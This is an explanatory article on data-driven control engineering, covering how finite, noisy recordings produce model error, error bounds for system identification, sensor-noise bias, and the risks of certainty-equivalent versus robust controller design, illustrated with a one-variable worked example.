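# Model error in data-driven control: how limited and noisy data limit what can be guaranteed about safety

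## What is data-driven control, and what does a safety guarantee promise?

Data-driven control is a branch of control engineering that uses recorded measurements of a physical system (a robot, a vehicle, a cooling plant) to design the algorithm that controls it. Engineers use it when they cannot derive the system's behaviour from physics, or can do so only roughly. The recordings are finite and noisy, so any model inferred from them is wrong by some unknown amount. A controller that works in theory may therefore fail on the real system, and much of the research is about what can still be proved about safety when the model is inexact. The field is active, with 182 papers since 2016 in the invited sessions on learning-based control at a single conference (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*).

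### State, input, dynamics and feedback

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. For a car driving straight toward a wall, these are its distance from the wall and its speed. The *input* is whatever the controller can command, here acceleration or braking. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input. For example, a car moving at 20 metres per second will be about 2 metres closer to the wall a tenth of a second later, and slightly slower if the brakes are on. Gusts of wind and patches of gravel also change the car's speed in ways the rule does not predict. Engineers call such disturbances *process noise*, and call the random error in the speedometer's reading *measurement noise*.

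In symbols, with t counting time steps,

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t),

where x is the state, u the input, f the dynamics and w the process noise. Schoellig and colleagues start from a slightly more general form, in which the noise may enter inside f and a second equation describes what the sensors report. Much of the literature drops that second equation and assumes that the controller can measure the state directly.

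A *controller*, which machine-learning researchers usually call a policy, is a rule for computing the input. If it uses the measured state to do so, it is a *feedback* controller, and the system and controller together form a *closed loop*. In cruise control, for example, the car measures its speed, compares it with the set speed and adjusts the throttle. Feedback can keep a system where we want it even when the system's properties change, such as when the car takes on passengers. But according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a standard textbook, badly designed feedback can make a system unstable, and feedback carries sensor noise into the system's motion. A cruise controller that reacts too strongly to a small shortfall in speed will overshoot the set speed, then brake too hard and undershoot it, and the swings may grow each time.

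### With a model or without one

If the engineer knows f, they can design the controller with standard methods, though this is not always easy. Often nobody knows f exactly. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that may pick up a load whose mass distribution no one has measured. In such cases, the engineer runs the system, records the inputs and the resulting states, and uses these data to design the controller.

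*Indirect* design uses the record to fit a model of the dynamics and then designs a controller for the model. *Direct* design computes the controller from the record without an explicit model. For linear systems, this is possible because of Willems' fundamental lemma. The lemma assumes that the dynamics are linear and noise-free, that the inputs can steer the whole state, and that the recorded inputs varied enough. Under these conditions, every trajectory the system could follow, up to a certain length, is a weighted sum of segments of the single recorded trajectory, so the recording can be used in place of a model.

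Direct methods don't avoid model error, at least in the cases where researchers have worked out the comparison with indirect methods, but the error is harder to see because there is no explicit model. *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control* (2026) looks at the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design that trades deviation from the target against control effort. One common direct version of it has exactly the same solution as fitting a model and then treating that model as the truth. *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations* (2021) covers direct methods that add a penalty term to cope with noise. These methods amount to a relaxed version of the indirect problem, with the penalty accounting for an implicit fitting step.

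Direct design is also not always the better choice in practice. *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2026) compares the two approaches on switched linear systems, which jump between several linear rules, using noisy state measurements. In its numerical experiments, the indirect approach could give tighter probabilistic guarantees and cope better with noise and outliers. The comparison covers only one class of system and one kind of task, checking stability, so it does not settle which approach is better in general. Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, suspect that the choice between direct and indirect is not the most fundamental question. Both approaches need data that contain enough information, and neither can work if the recorded inputs and states are all zero.

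The indirect route is convenient for safety work because the *model error* appears as a separate quantity that one can try to bound. This error is the gap between the learned model's prediction and what the true dynamics would give without noise.

### Stability and safety

Two properties come up in nearly every guarantee. The first, *stability*, means that the state settles near its target. Formally, in a system without noise, a state that starts close to the target stays close, and asymptotic stability also requires it to converge to the target. Noise keeps pushing the state away, so it can't converge to a point. The usual substitute, input-to-state stability, bounds the distance from the target by a term that depends on the starting state and fades with time, plus a term that depends on the size of the disturbance and does not fade. For a learned model, Schoellig and colleagues count the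 model error as part of that disturbance.

*Safety* means that the state and the input always stay within their limits. For example, a car never touches the wall, and a motor never exceeds its rated current. Safety is different from stability, because a stable system can exceed a limit on its way to the target, and a safe system may never settle.

Checking the limits at each moment is not enough to guarantee safety. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives the simplest example, a robot moving toward a wall at speed v with maximum deceleration b. It needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. For the car at 20 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is 25 metres. If the car is 20 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not broken any limit, but it will hit the wall at about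 9 metres per second even if it brakes fully from that moment.

So engineers distinguish the states that satisfy the limits now from a smaller set of states that are safe for all future time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the first set the constraint set. Engineers find the smaller set using invariance. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If such a set lies entirely within the limits, starting in it guarantees safety for all future time. If the controller has not yet been chosen, engineers use a *control invariant* set, where every state has some permitted input that keeps the system in the set. For the car approaching the wall, the largest such set within the limits consists of the states at least one braking distance away.

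A wrong model can classify unsafe states as safe. Suppose the engineer's figure of 8 came from tests on dry asphalt, but the road is now wet and the brakes can achieve only 4. The true braking distance is then 50 metres. At that speed, the model classifies every state between 25 and 50 metres from the wall as safe, but a crash is certain from any of them unless someone steers.

### A one-variable example

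A system with a single state variable shows most of this in a few lines of arithmetic:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The target is x = 0 and the limit is |x| ≤ 1. The noise w averages zero and always stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The true value of a is 1.2, but the designer does not know it.

With no control (u = 0), the state grows by 20% a step. If it starts at 0.1 and there is no noise, it passes the limit on the thirteenth step. Even if it starts at zero, it passes the limit on the seventh step when the noise pushes it by 0.1 in the same direction every time.

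Now suppose for a moment that the designer does know a. The controller u = −0.7x gives

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t) + w(t) = 0.5x(t) + w(t),

so each step halves the state and adds a little noise. Both properties follow. For stability, the effect of the starting point shrinks by half each step, while the accumulated noise can never exceed 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, which sums to 0.2. The state therefore satisfies |x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ·|x(0)| + 0.2 and ends up within about 0.2 of the target. For safety, take any state with |x| ≤ 1. The next one has size at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is well inside the limit, so the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant set.

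The whole interval is safe here only because the example puts no limit on the input. If the input could not exceed 0.25 in size, the strongest correction to a large positive x under the worst noise would make the next state 1.2x − 0.25 + 0.1, which is no larger than x only when x ≤ 0.75. A state of 0.8 is still within the limit, but nine steps of the worst noise would push it over, even with the strongest correction at every step.

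### Worst-case guarantees and guarantees with probability 1−δ

The calculation above gives a *worst-case* guarantee, meaning that the limit holds for every sequence of noise values no larger than 0.1. Such a guarantee requires a bound on the noise. If w instead followed a normal distribution, which has no largest possible value, no controller could keep |x| ≤ 1 forever, because eventually a single disturbance would be large enough to break the limit. We could then guarantee only that the limit holds with a stated probability, usually written 1−δ, where δ is the accepted chance of failure.

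Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. At the highest level, the controller satisfies hard constraints, which always hold. At the middle level, constraints hold with at least a chosen probability. At the lowest level, the design only encourages the controller to satisfy the constraints, for instance by adding a penalty for breaking them. This lowest level is common in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, but it is hardly a guarantee in the sense used here.

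The strength of a probabilistic guarantee depends on what the probability refers to. If the probability of safety is 99% *per step* and failures are independent, the chance of at least one violation over 100 steps is about 63%. A 99% guarantee for the whole run is far stronger because it limits that chance to 1%.

In data-driven control, the probability often refers to the noise in the recorded data. A typical error bound holds with probability at least 1−δ over the possible recordings. If δ = 0.05 and a hundred engineers each record their own data on the same machine and compute a bound from it, the true error will exceed the bound for at most five of them on average. Those engineers usually can't tell from their data that their bound is wrong, and the controllers they build will rely on it until someone collects more data.

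Worst-case guarantees have this problem too. They hold only if the noise stays below 0.1, a bound that someone had to supply. Brunke and colleagues make the general point that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem.

### Ignorance and randomness

The designer of the one-variable system is unsure about two things, the value of a and the next value of w. Uncertainty about a is called *epistemic*, because more information would reduce it, and uncertainty about w is called *aleatoric*, because it comes from randomness that remains however much one learns. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of someone who may be equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word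 but not the result of the coin toss.

The example shows why more data reduce the uncertainty about a but not the uncertainty about the next w. The designer knows the input, so each recorded step gives x(t+1) − u(t), which equals a·x(t) + w(t). Dividing by x(t) gives a plus an error of w(t)/x(t). One step from x = 0.5 therefore determines a only to within 0.2, so if the true value is 1.2, the estimate could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4. But a is the same at every step while the noise varies around zero, so over many steps the errors tend to cancel and the estimate becomes more accurate. The next w is a fresh draw, so even after a million recorded steps, when the designer might know a to several decimal places, they would still be unable to predict the next state to better than 0.1.

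The textbook distinction is less clear in practice, because what counts as random depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can capture learnable structure in apparent noise. For example, a car with a wind sensor could predict some of the disturbance that a car without one has to treat as random.

The other qualification is that the kind of data matters. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty never shrinks with more data of the same kind, although a single observation from elsewhere can remove it. In the one-variable system, if every recorded step starts at x = 0, the term a·x(t) is always zero, so even a million steps give no information about a. One step from x = 1 narrows a to within 0.1. Unfortunately, the states that give the most information about a are also the closest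 to the limit.

### From data to guarantee

The controller u = −0.7x was designed using the known value a = 1.2. A designer who has only a recording must first use the data to build a model, here an estimate of a, and bound its error, either with certainty or with probability 1−δ. The designer then looks for a controller that keeps |x| ≤ 1 for every value of a within the bound. The guarantee is the proof that the controller does this. If the bound is too small, the true a may lie outside it, in which case the proof does not apply to the real system. There may be no controller that works for every value of a if the bound is too large.

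## How do limited and noisy data turn into model error?

Noise in the recordings causes error in the estimates made from them. The size of the error depends on the experiment, and for the one-variable system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t) it can be calculated with a little algebra. Suppose the designer places the system at x = 0.5, applies no input, records the next state, and repeats this N times. For now, assume the sensor is perfect, so only the process noise w disturbs the recordings.

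*Least squares*, the standard fitting method, picks the value of a that makes the squared gaps between predicted and recorded next states add up to as little as possible. If trial i starts at xᵢ and ends at yᵢ, that sum is Σ(yᵢ − a·xᵢ)². Setting its derivative to zero gives the estimate

â = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ².

Each yᵢ equals a·xᵢ + wᵢ, so the error of the estimate is

â − a = Σxᵢwᵢ / Σxᵢ².

Because every trial starts at 0.5, the error in a is the average noise divided by 0.5. The noise never exceeds 0.1 in size, so its standard deviation is at most 0.1, and the average of N independent noise values has a standard deviation of at most 0.1/√N. The typical size of the error in a, its *standard error*, is therefore at most 0.1/(0.5·√N). This bound is 0.1 for 4 trials, 0.04 for 25 and 0.02 for 100.

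The designer can reduce the standard error with less noise, more trials or a larger starting state. Control engineers call the last of these *excitation*, meaning how strongly the recorded data vary in the directions that matter for the model. Halving the noise or doubling the starting state halves the error, but halving it through more trials alone takes four times as many. Starting at x = 1 would give a standard error of 0.02 after 25 trials, but without control the next state would lie between 1.1 and 1.3, beyond the limit, every time. An input could pull the state back without reducing the information in the data, though choosing it safely already requires a rough idea of a.

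A guarantee needs a limit on the error, and a standard error gives only its typical size. For bounded noise, Hoeffding's inequality provides such a limit. After 100 trials from 0.5, the error in a is at most 0.054 with probability at least 95%, and at most 0.078 with probability at least 99.9%. Cutting the accepted chance of failure by a factor of 50 therefore widens the bound by less than half.

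### Many states and inputs

Real systems have several states that affect each other. In the linear case the dynamics are x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t), where A and B are now tables of unknown numbers (matrices). Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved a widely used bound for this case. Their experiment starts the system at zero, drives it with random inputs for T steps, resets it, and repeats this N times. The fit uses only the last step of each run, which makes the N data points independent. If N is at least 8(n+p) + 16·log(4/δ), then with probability at least 1−δ

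‖Â − A‖ ≤ (16σ_w/√λ_min) · √((n+2p)·log(36/δ)/N).

The left side is the largest error that Â can make in predicting the next state from any state of length one. On the right, n is the number of states, p the number of inputs, σ_w the standard deviation of the noise and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. The symbol λ_min measures excitation. The random inputs and the noise spread the state out during a run, and λ_min is the variance of the state at the end of the run in the direction where it has spread least.

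The expression has the same form as in the one-variable case, with noise in the numerator and excitation times √N in the denominator. It also depends on n and p roughly as one would expect, since A and B together contain n(n+p) unknown numbers and each recorded step supplies n, so determining them all would take n+p steps even without noise.

The least excited direction sets the error bound, because the bound covers every direction and must be as large as the worst error. In a system with two states whose standard deviations are 1 and 0.01, the entries of A that multiply the second state affect the recordings a hundred times less than those that multiply the first. The noise is the same size for both, so the errors in the second state's entries are about a hundred times larger. Similarly, data recorded only on straight roads contain a lot of information about how a car brakes and very little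 about how it corners. B is easier to estimate because the experimenter randomises the inputs directly. Its bound is the same except that σ_u, the standard deviation of the inputs, replaces √λ_min.

The bound scales correctly, but its constants are too large for practical use. For one state, one input and δ = 0.05, they make the bound about 71 standard errors. If the state varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise were normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 runs would give a bound of about 1.4 on the error in a, which is larger than a. The designer also could not compute the bound, because λ_min depends on the unknown A and B.

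Dean and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two alternatives. One is a bound that uses the recorded states instead of λ_min. In the same example it comes to about 4.9 standard errors, or 0.1, but it still requires independent samples. The other is the *bootstrap*, in which the designer simulates many new data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and measures how far the new estimates scatter around the original estimate. The bootstrap can use every step of every run, but its stated confidence is only approximate, and for critical systems the paper refers readers back to the proved bounds.

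### One long recording

Engineers often have only one long recording of a machine because they can't reset it hundreds of times. Each state in the recording depends on all the noise before it, so the data points are not independent. Older analyses handled this by treating points far enough apart in time as nearly independent. Their bounds got worse for systems in which the effect of past noise fades slowly, which suggested that nearly unstable systems are the hardest to learn.

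Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, showed that this is backwards. In a system that forgets slowly, the noise accumulates into larger states, and larger states mean more excitation. For a one-variable system driven only by normally distributed noise for T steps, they found that the least-squares error behaves in three ways, up to constant factors:

- √((1−|a|)·log(1/δ)/T) if |a| is clearly below 1,
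- log(1/δ)/T if |a| is very close to 1,
- log(1/δ)/|a|ᵀ if |a| is above 1.

For a = 1.2, the error therefore shrinks exponentially with the length of the recording. This is of limited use for safety, because after 25 steps without control the typical state is about 8 in size, well beyond the limit of 1, even if the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1.

The size of the noise does not appear in these formulas because it has two effects that cancel. Noise obscures each recorded step, but here it is also the only thing that moves the state. A less noisy machine therefore helps only if something else provides the excitation.

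Cleverer methods mostly cannot get by with much less data than least squares. Jedra and Proutiere (2019), in *Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification*, derived a minimum number of observations for each system. The minimum applies to any estimator that also works on slightly different systems, a condition that excludes an estimator that always answers 1.2. By their formula, estimating a to within 0.05 with 95% probability from a noise-driven recording takes at least 320 observations if a = 0.5, and at least 13 if a = 1.2. For many systems, least squares achieves these minimums up to constant factors.

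The upper bounds were still loose as late as this year. Zhou and Tu (2026), in *CLT-Optimal Parameter Error Bounds for Linear System Identification*, found systems for which the best earlier bounds overstate the squared error by a factor equal to the number of states. The earlier bounds in effect treat every direction as if it were the worst one, which makes them loose when excitation or noise differs a lot between directions. Zhou and Tu proved sharper bounds for stable systems, and for any linear system with enough separate recordings. They also point out a case where least squares converges to the truth with separate recordings but never with a single one, however long. It arises when the same unstable growth factor belongs to more than one independent direction, as in two copies of the running example fitted jointly.

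All of this assumes noise with few extreme values. *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yang and Shin, 2026) requires only that the average of |w|ᵖ be finite for some power p above 2 (here p is not the number of inputs). The guaranteed error then shrinks like T^(−1/2+1/p), ignoring logarithms. For p = 4 that is T^(−1/4), so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data, instead of 4 times.

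### Systems that need exponentially many data

The *sample complexity* is the number of samples needed for a given accuracy and confidence. For most systems in the theory, it grows modestly with the number of states, but this result assumes that noise or inputs reach every state directly. In *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, Tsiamis and Pappas (2021) dropped that assumption and proved that, for some classes of linear systems, the number of samples needed to estimate A grows at least exponentially with the number of states, whatever algorithm is used.

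Suppose a system is a chain of n states in which the input moves only the last state, and each state passes a fraction μ of its motion to the one before it. The input's effect on the first state is then scaled by μⁿ⁻¹. With μ = 0.5 and ten states, this factor is about 0.002, so the first state barely moves and the recorded data contain almost no information about how it behaves.

Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* that a controller sometimes does need to know the front of the chain this precisely. They built two chains that differ only in the sign of the link to the front state, which does not settle by itself. A feedback rule that stabilises one chain fails on the other, so the designer has to learn the sign, and the only evidence for it is that faint signal. For μ = 0.5, inputs of average energy one and a 95% chance of success,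 their theorem gives a minimum of 243 samples when the input takes 5 steps to reach every state, and about 249,000 when it takes 10.

These are worst cases within a class of systems, and in this construction the noise enters only at the front of the chain. The paper left open whether stabilisation can be exponentially hard when noise affects every state. It also shows that, for systems whose links are not too weak, the data requirement is at most exponential in the number of steps the input needs to reach every state, not in the number of states. A large machine with many motors may therefore be much easier to learn than a small one with a single motor at the end of a chain.

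### Nonlinear systems

Most machines are nonlinear, but many can be described by equations in which the unknown numbers still enter linearly. In a pendulum, for example, gravity acts through the sine of the angle, a known function, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the rod's length, which may be unknown. Least squares works as before, with the known functions (*features*) in place of the state.

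In *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved that random inputs excite such a system enough to give the familiar 1/√T error rate if the features are *real-analytic*, meaning that near every point the function equals its own power series. Polynomials, sines and exponentials all qualify. Such a function can't be zero throughout one region and non-zero in another, so every coefficient has some effect on the data whichever region the state visits. The theorem also requires bounded noise, a system that stays stable during the experiment, and noise and inputs that are not restricted to a few isolated values. For example, if an input acts through its sine and the experimenter applies only −π and π, the sine is always zero and the recording shows no effect of the input.

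In simulations of a pendulum and of a drone with 13 states, the error fell at the predicted rate. The theoretical bound was larger than the observed error by a constant factor, as with the linear bounds. The proof shows that suitable excitation constants exist but gives no formula for them, so an engineer cannot use it to calculate in advance how long to record.

Designing a controller also requires knowing where in the state space the model is accurate. *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* (2026) gives a bound on the one-step prediction error that varies with the state and input and holds for all states and inputs at once with probability at least 1−δ. The bound covers models in which one unknown parameter, such as a mass, appears in several equations. Like the pendulum result, it assumes that the engineer has the right features.

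### Sensor noise and bias

Unlike the errors discussed so far, some errors do not shrink as the amount of data grows. They are more dangerous because the standard error still shrinks, so the estimate looks increasingly accurate.

Measurement noise causes one of them. Suppose the sensor reports z = x + v, where v is a random error with variance 0.0625 (a standard deviation of 0.25), and the designer fits the model to the readings. The mean-square state is 0.25, as in the trials from 0.5. Sensor error in the recorded *next* state only adds scatter, much like process noise. Sensor error in the recorded *starting* state does something else. It makes the readings vary in ways that the next state does not follow, so the fitted line comes out too flat. With plenty of data, the least-squares estimate approaches

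a · 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 1.2 · 0.8 = 0.96.

Without control, the true system grows by 20% a step, but the fitted one decays by 4%, so an unstable system looks stable. A million trials would only make the designer more certain of the wrong growth factor, 0.96. In this example, any sensor variance above 0.05 pushes the estimated factor below 1.

Researchers in fluid mechanics ran into this problem with *dynamic mode decomposition*, a method that fits a linear model to successive snapshots of a flow. In *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise* (2015), Dawson, Hemati and colleagues derived the size of the bias and demonstrated corrections on simulated and experimental data. As in the example, sensor noise typically shrinks the estimated growth factors, which makes systems look more damped than they are, according to the review *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition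 Algorithms* (2023). *De-Biasing the Dynamic Mode Decomposition for Applied Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2015) traces the bias to the assumption that some of the snapshots are exact, and shows that popular remedies such as averaging leave a systematic bias.

The most direct of Dawson and colleagues' corrections subtracts the known noise variance. In the example, this means dividing by 0.3125 − 0.0625 instead of 0.3125, which restores 1.2. The correction requires an accurate estimate of the sensor's noise variance. An estimate of 0.125, twice the true value, would give 1.6. Dawson and colleagues also combine a fit forwards in time with one backwards in time, and use a version of *total least squares*, which allows for errors in all the readings instead of only the later ones.

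### The wrong kind of model, and places the data never reach

A model can also be too simple for the system. Suppose the true rule is 1.2x + 0.4x³ instead of 1.2x, and the designer fits a straight line to trials from x = 0.5. The true next state from there is 0.65 on average, so the estimate of a approaches 1.3. The model then correctly predicts the average next state from x = 0.5, but at x = 1 it predicts 1.3 when the true value is 1.6. More trials from x = 0.5 will not reduce that error of 0.3.

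The usual error bounds do not cover this, because they are derived by assuming that a true value of a exists. They shrink around 1.3 as N grows. Schoellig and colleagues list the same weakness for Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution over the coefficients. Its bounds are overconfident if the chosen features are wrong. Trials from other starting points would expose the problem here, because a single line can't fit both 0.5 and 1, but someone has to think to run them.

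Even when a model has the right form, the data cannot identify a coefficient if they never include states where it has an effect. Musavi and colleagues give an example in which the next state is a·f(x−4) + b·u + w, where u is the input and w is the noise. The term f(x−4) is zero whenever x is below 4 and rises smoothly after that, so f is not real-analytic. The inputs stay between −2 and 2 and the noise between −1 and 1, so a state that starts at zero never gets past 3. In their simulation, the error in b went to zero while the error in a stayed at its initial value. A controller that later used larger inputs could push the state above 4, where the data give no information about the system's behavior.

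### Data recorded under a controller

Many recordings come from machines that are already running under some controller, since an unstable machine cannot safely run without one. This causes trouble of its own. Suppose the effect of the input is also unknown, so that the system is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t) with true values a = 1.2 and b = 1, and the recording comes from the controller u = −0.7x. Then

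x(t+1) = (a − 0.7b)·x(t) + w(t),

and the data determine only the combination a − 0.7b, which is 0.5. The pair a = 1.9, b = 2 fits equally well. So does a = 0.5, b = 0, a system that is stable by itself and does not respond to the input at all. A designer who believed that model would see no harm in switching the controller off. Tsiamis and colleagues use the many-variable version of this ambiguity in their proofs: under a fixed linear feedback rule, there are always different pairs A and B that produce the same behaviour.

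The standard fix is to add a small random signal to the controller's command. Because the signal is known and unrelated to the state, the designer can estimate b from its effect. Musavi and colleagues proved that the least-squares error still shrinks at a rate of 1/√T under such a perturbed controller, given their other assumptions. But this can be slow. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a perturbation half that size, the standard error of b is about 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 10,000. A larger perturbation would speed up the estimate, but it would also push the state closer to its limit.

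Even when the designer knows b, data collected under a good controller reveal less about a, because the controller keeps the state small. Under u = −0.7x, the only excitation is the noise that the controller has not yet removed, and the standard error of a after T steps is about 0.87/√T. After 100 steps it is 0.087, compared with at most 0.02 for 100 trials from x = 0.5.

Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2023), in *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for linear systems. They consider a controller learned from data that were recorded under a stabilising controller with an added exploration signal of limited energy. The learned controller's performance falls short of the best possible by at least a measure of how hard the system is to control, divided by the product of the number of data points and a signal-to-noise ratio.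 That ratio depends on how easily the exploration signal and the noise each move the state.

### Predicting many steps ahead

Controllers that plan use the model many times in a row, feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point. Suppose 25 trials from x = 0.5 give an estimate of 1.28, two standard errors above the true value of 1.2. From x = 0.1 without input, the one-step prediction is wrong by only 0.008, but over ten steps the true system multiplies a state by 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 and the model multiplies it by 1.28¹⁰ ≈ 11.8. The model predicts a state of 1.18, beyond the limit, but the true state would be 0.62 without noise. An estimate of 1.12 would predict 0.31, which is worse for safety because the designer would think the state was farther from the limit than it is.

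*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes compounding error as a central weakness of planning with learned models. For a general model, how fast the error compounds depends on how strongly the dynamics spread nearby states apart. If each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, and each prediction adds an error of at most ε, the error after H steps is at most ε·(Lᴴ−1)/(L−1). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same growth more roughly. With L = 1.2, a one-step error of 0.01 can grow to 0.26 after ten steps.

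Asadi and colleagues propose a model that predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of inputs at once, so it never uses its own predictions as inputs. In their experiments, this led to better choices of action than a one-step model, but it is not necessarily more accurate. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) compares the two approaches on linear systems. The running example can illustrate the difference with 25 uncontrolled runs of ten steps from x = 0.5, ignoring the safety limit, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Fitting the ten-step factor of 6.2 directly gives a standard error of about 0.37, because each run's outcome includes ten steps of accumulated noise. Fitting a to all 250 recorded steps and raising it to the tenth power gives a standard error of about 0.22. The one-step model is more accurate here because its form is exactly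 right. If its form were wrong, as with the straight line fitted to a cubic, the direct fit would at least avoid applying the wrong one-step model ten times in a row.

Feedback can keep prediction errors from growing. Under u = −0.7x, the true system multiplies the state by 0.5 each step and the model with â = 1.28 multiplies it by 0.58. Both states decay to zero, so the gap between them does too. With L = 0.5, one-step errors of 0.01 add up to at most 0.02, however far ahead the model predicts. The same error in a that ruins a ten-step forecast without control does little damage under feedback, provided that the controller stabilises the true system.

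## What goes wrong when a controller treats its model as exact?

The simplest way to use a learned model is to design the controller as if the model were exact. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. In the one-variable example, suppose the designer prefers small inputs and only wants the state to shrink by 10% a step. The input u = −(â − 0.9)·x would do this if a were equal to the estimate â. On the true system it gives

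x(t+1) = (0.9 + (a − â))·x(t) + w(t),

so the whole error in a ends up in the number that multiplies the state. An overestimate does no harm here, because it only makes the control stronger than intended. An underestimate of more than 0.1 pushes the multiplier above 1, and the state grows.

This can easily happen with four trials from x = 0.5. If the noise is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, it will be −0.1 in all four trials one time in sixteen. The estimate is then 1.0 and the true multiplier 1.1, so the state grows by 10% a step when the designer expects it to shrink by 10%. If the noise is instead spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the loop is unstable about one time in 24. The designer may not notice at first, because near x = 0.1 the model's prediction is off by only 0.02, much less than the noise.

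A smaller error can leave the loop stable but unsafe. With â = 1.12 the multiplier is 0.98, so the effect of the starting point fades, but the accumulated noise can reach 0.1/(1 − 0.98) = 5, and the limit is 1. With a target multiplier of 0.9, a state of 1 moves to at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, exactly the limit, so any underestimate of a invalidates the worst-case guarantee. With evenly spread noise, half of all recordings lead to an underestimate.

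Aiming for 0.7 fixes this, because the loop then stays stable for any underestimate of a below 0.3 and within the limit for any underestimate up to 0.2. A single trial from x = 0.5 determines a to within 0.2, so one trial is enough for the guarantee. However, the controller needs larger inputs. With a correct estimate, it applies 0.5 at x = 1 instead of 0.3.

Designers often leave this choice to an optimiser, such as the linear-quadratic regulator, which may give a very small margin. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-variable case in which a is 1.05 and the cost function weights squared inputs 1,000 times as heavily as squared states. When a is estimated as 1.01, certainty equivalence gives u = −0.0424x. With this controller, the state shrinks by about 3% a step on the model but grows by about 0.8% a step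 on the true system.

### The three-state experiment

Dean and colleagues measured how often this happens in a simulated system with three states. Without control, each state grows by 1% a step and also gains 1% of its neighbours' values. Each state has its own input, and the cost function again weights inputs 1,000 times as heavily as states. They identified the system by applying random inputs, with the same variance as the noise, in runs of six steps. They repeated the identification 100 times to see how much the results varied by chance. The bootstrap gave conservative error estimates, about twice as large as the true errors.

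After 60 runs, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions, even though 60 runs contain 360 recorded steps and the model has only 18 unknown numbers. Stability is easily lost because even the optimal controller computed from the exact system leaves multipliers of about 0.96 to 0.97. An error of 0.03 or 0.04 in the wrong direction is enough to make the loop unstable, and after 60 runs the standard error of a single entry of A is already about 0.02.

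In the 20 or so failures, the design procedure gave no warning. It produces a controller that works perfectly on the model, and the designer has to run a separate check, using a bound on the model error, to find out whether the controller might fail on the real system.

Dean and colleagues' alternative, *coarse-identification control*, builds that check into the design. It has three steps:

1. Fit a model by least squares.
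2. Bound its error, using a theorem, the bootstrap or prior knowledge.
3. Search for a controller that performs well on the model and provably stabilises every system within the bound.

The third step treats the model error as a disturbance that the system inflicts on itself. In one variable, an error of at most ε in a acts like an extra disturbance of size up to ε|x|. A loop with a multiplier m between 0 and 1 amplifies a constant disturbance by a factor of 1/(1 − m). If the product

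γ = ε/(1 − m)

is below 1, the disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop, and the loop is stable. For m = 0.9 this requires ε < 0.1, and for m = 0.7 it requires ε < 0.3, the same figures as before. For many states, the method replaces 1/(1 − m) with the largest amplification of a persistent disturbance at any frequency, and adds a term for the error in B. The cost on the true system is then at most the cost on the model divided by 1 − γ. The optimiser minimises this upper bound.

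If no controller achieves γ < 1, the solver returns "infeasible", and the designer knows that the model is too uncertain. This is a large practical advantage over a controller that fails without warning. However, the solver may also return "infeasible" when a robust controller exists, because the proof uses only the size of the error and not the fact that the error is the same at every step. The guarantee still depends on the bound from step two being correct.

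In the experiment, the certainty-equivalent controller often had a lower cost than the robust ones when it did stabilise the system. Dean and colleagues also tested a robust variant that fixes γ at 0.999 and otherwise minimises the cost on the model. This variant requires stability for every system within the bound but does not minimise the worst-case cost. Its cost above the optimum was nearly ten times smaller than that of the original robust design, but they had no proof of how much data it needs.

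### When certainty equivalence is the better choice

Theoretical results at first favoured robust design. Dean and colleagues proved that the extra cost of their robust controller, relative to the best possible controller, is at most proportional to the model error. There was no comparable result for certainty equivalence until Mania, Tu and Recht proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that its extra cost is at most proportional to the square of the error when the error is small enough.

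When the model error is small, it raises the cost in proportion to the square of the error. A small error in the model causes a proportionally small error in the controller. The cost is flat at the best controller, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small controller error raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that error.

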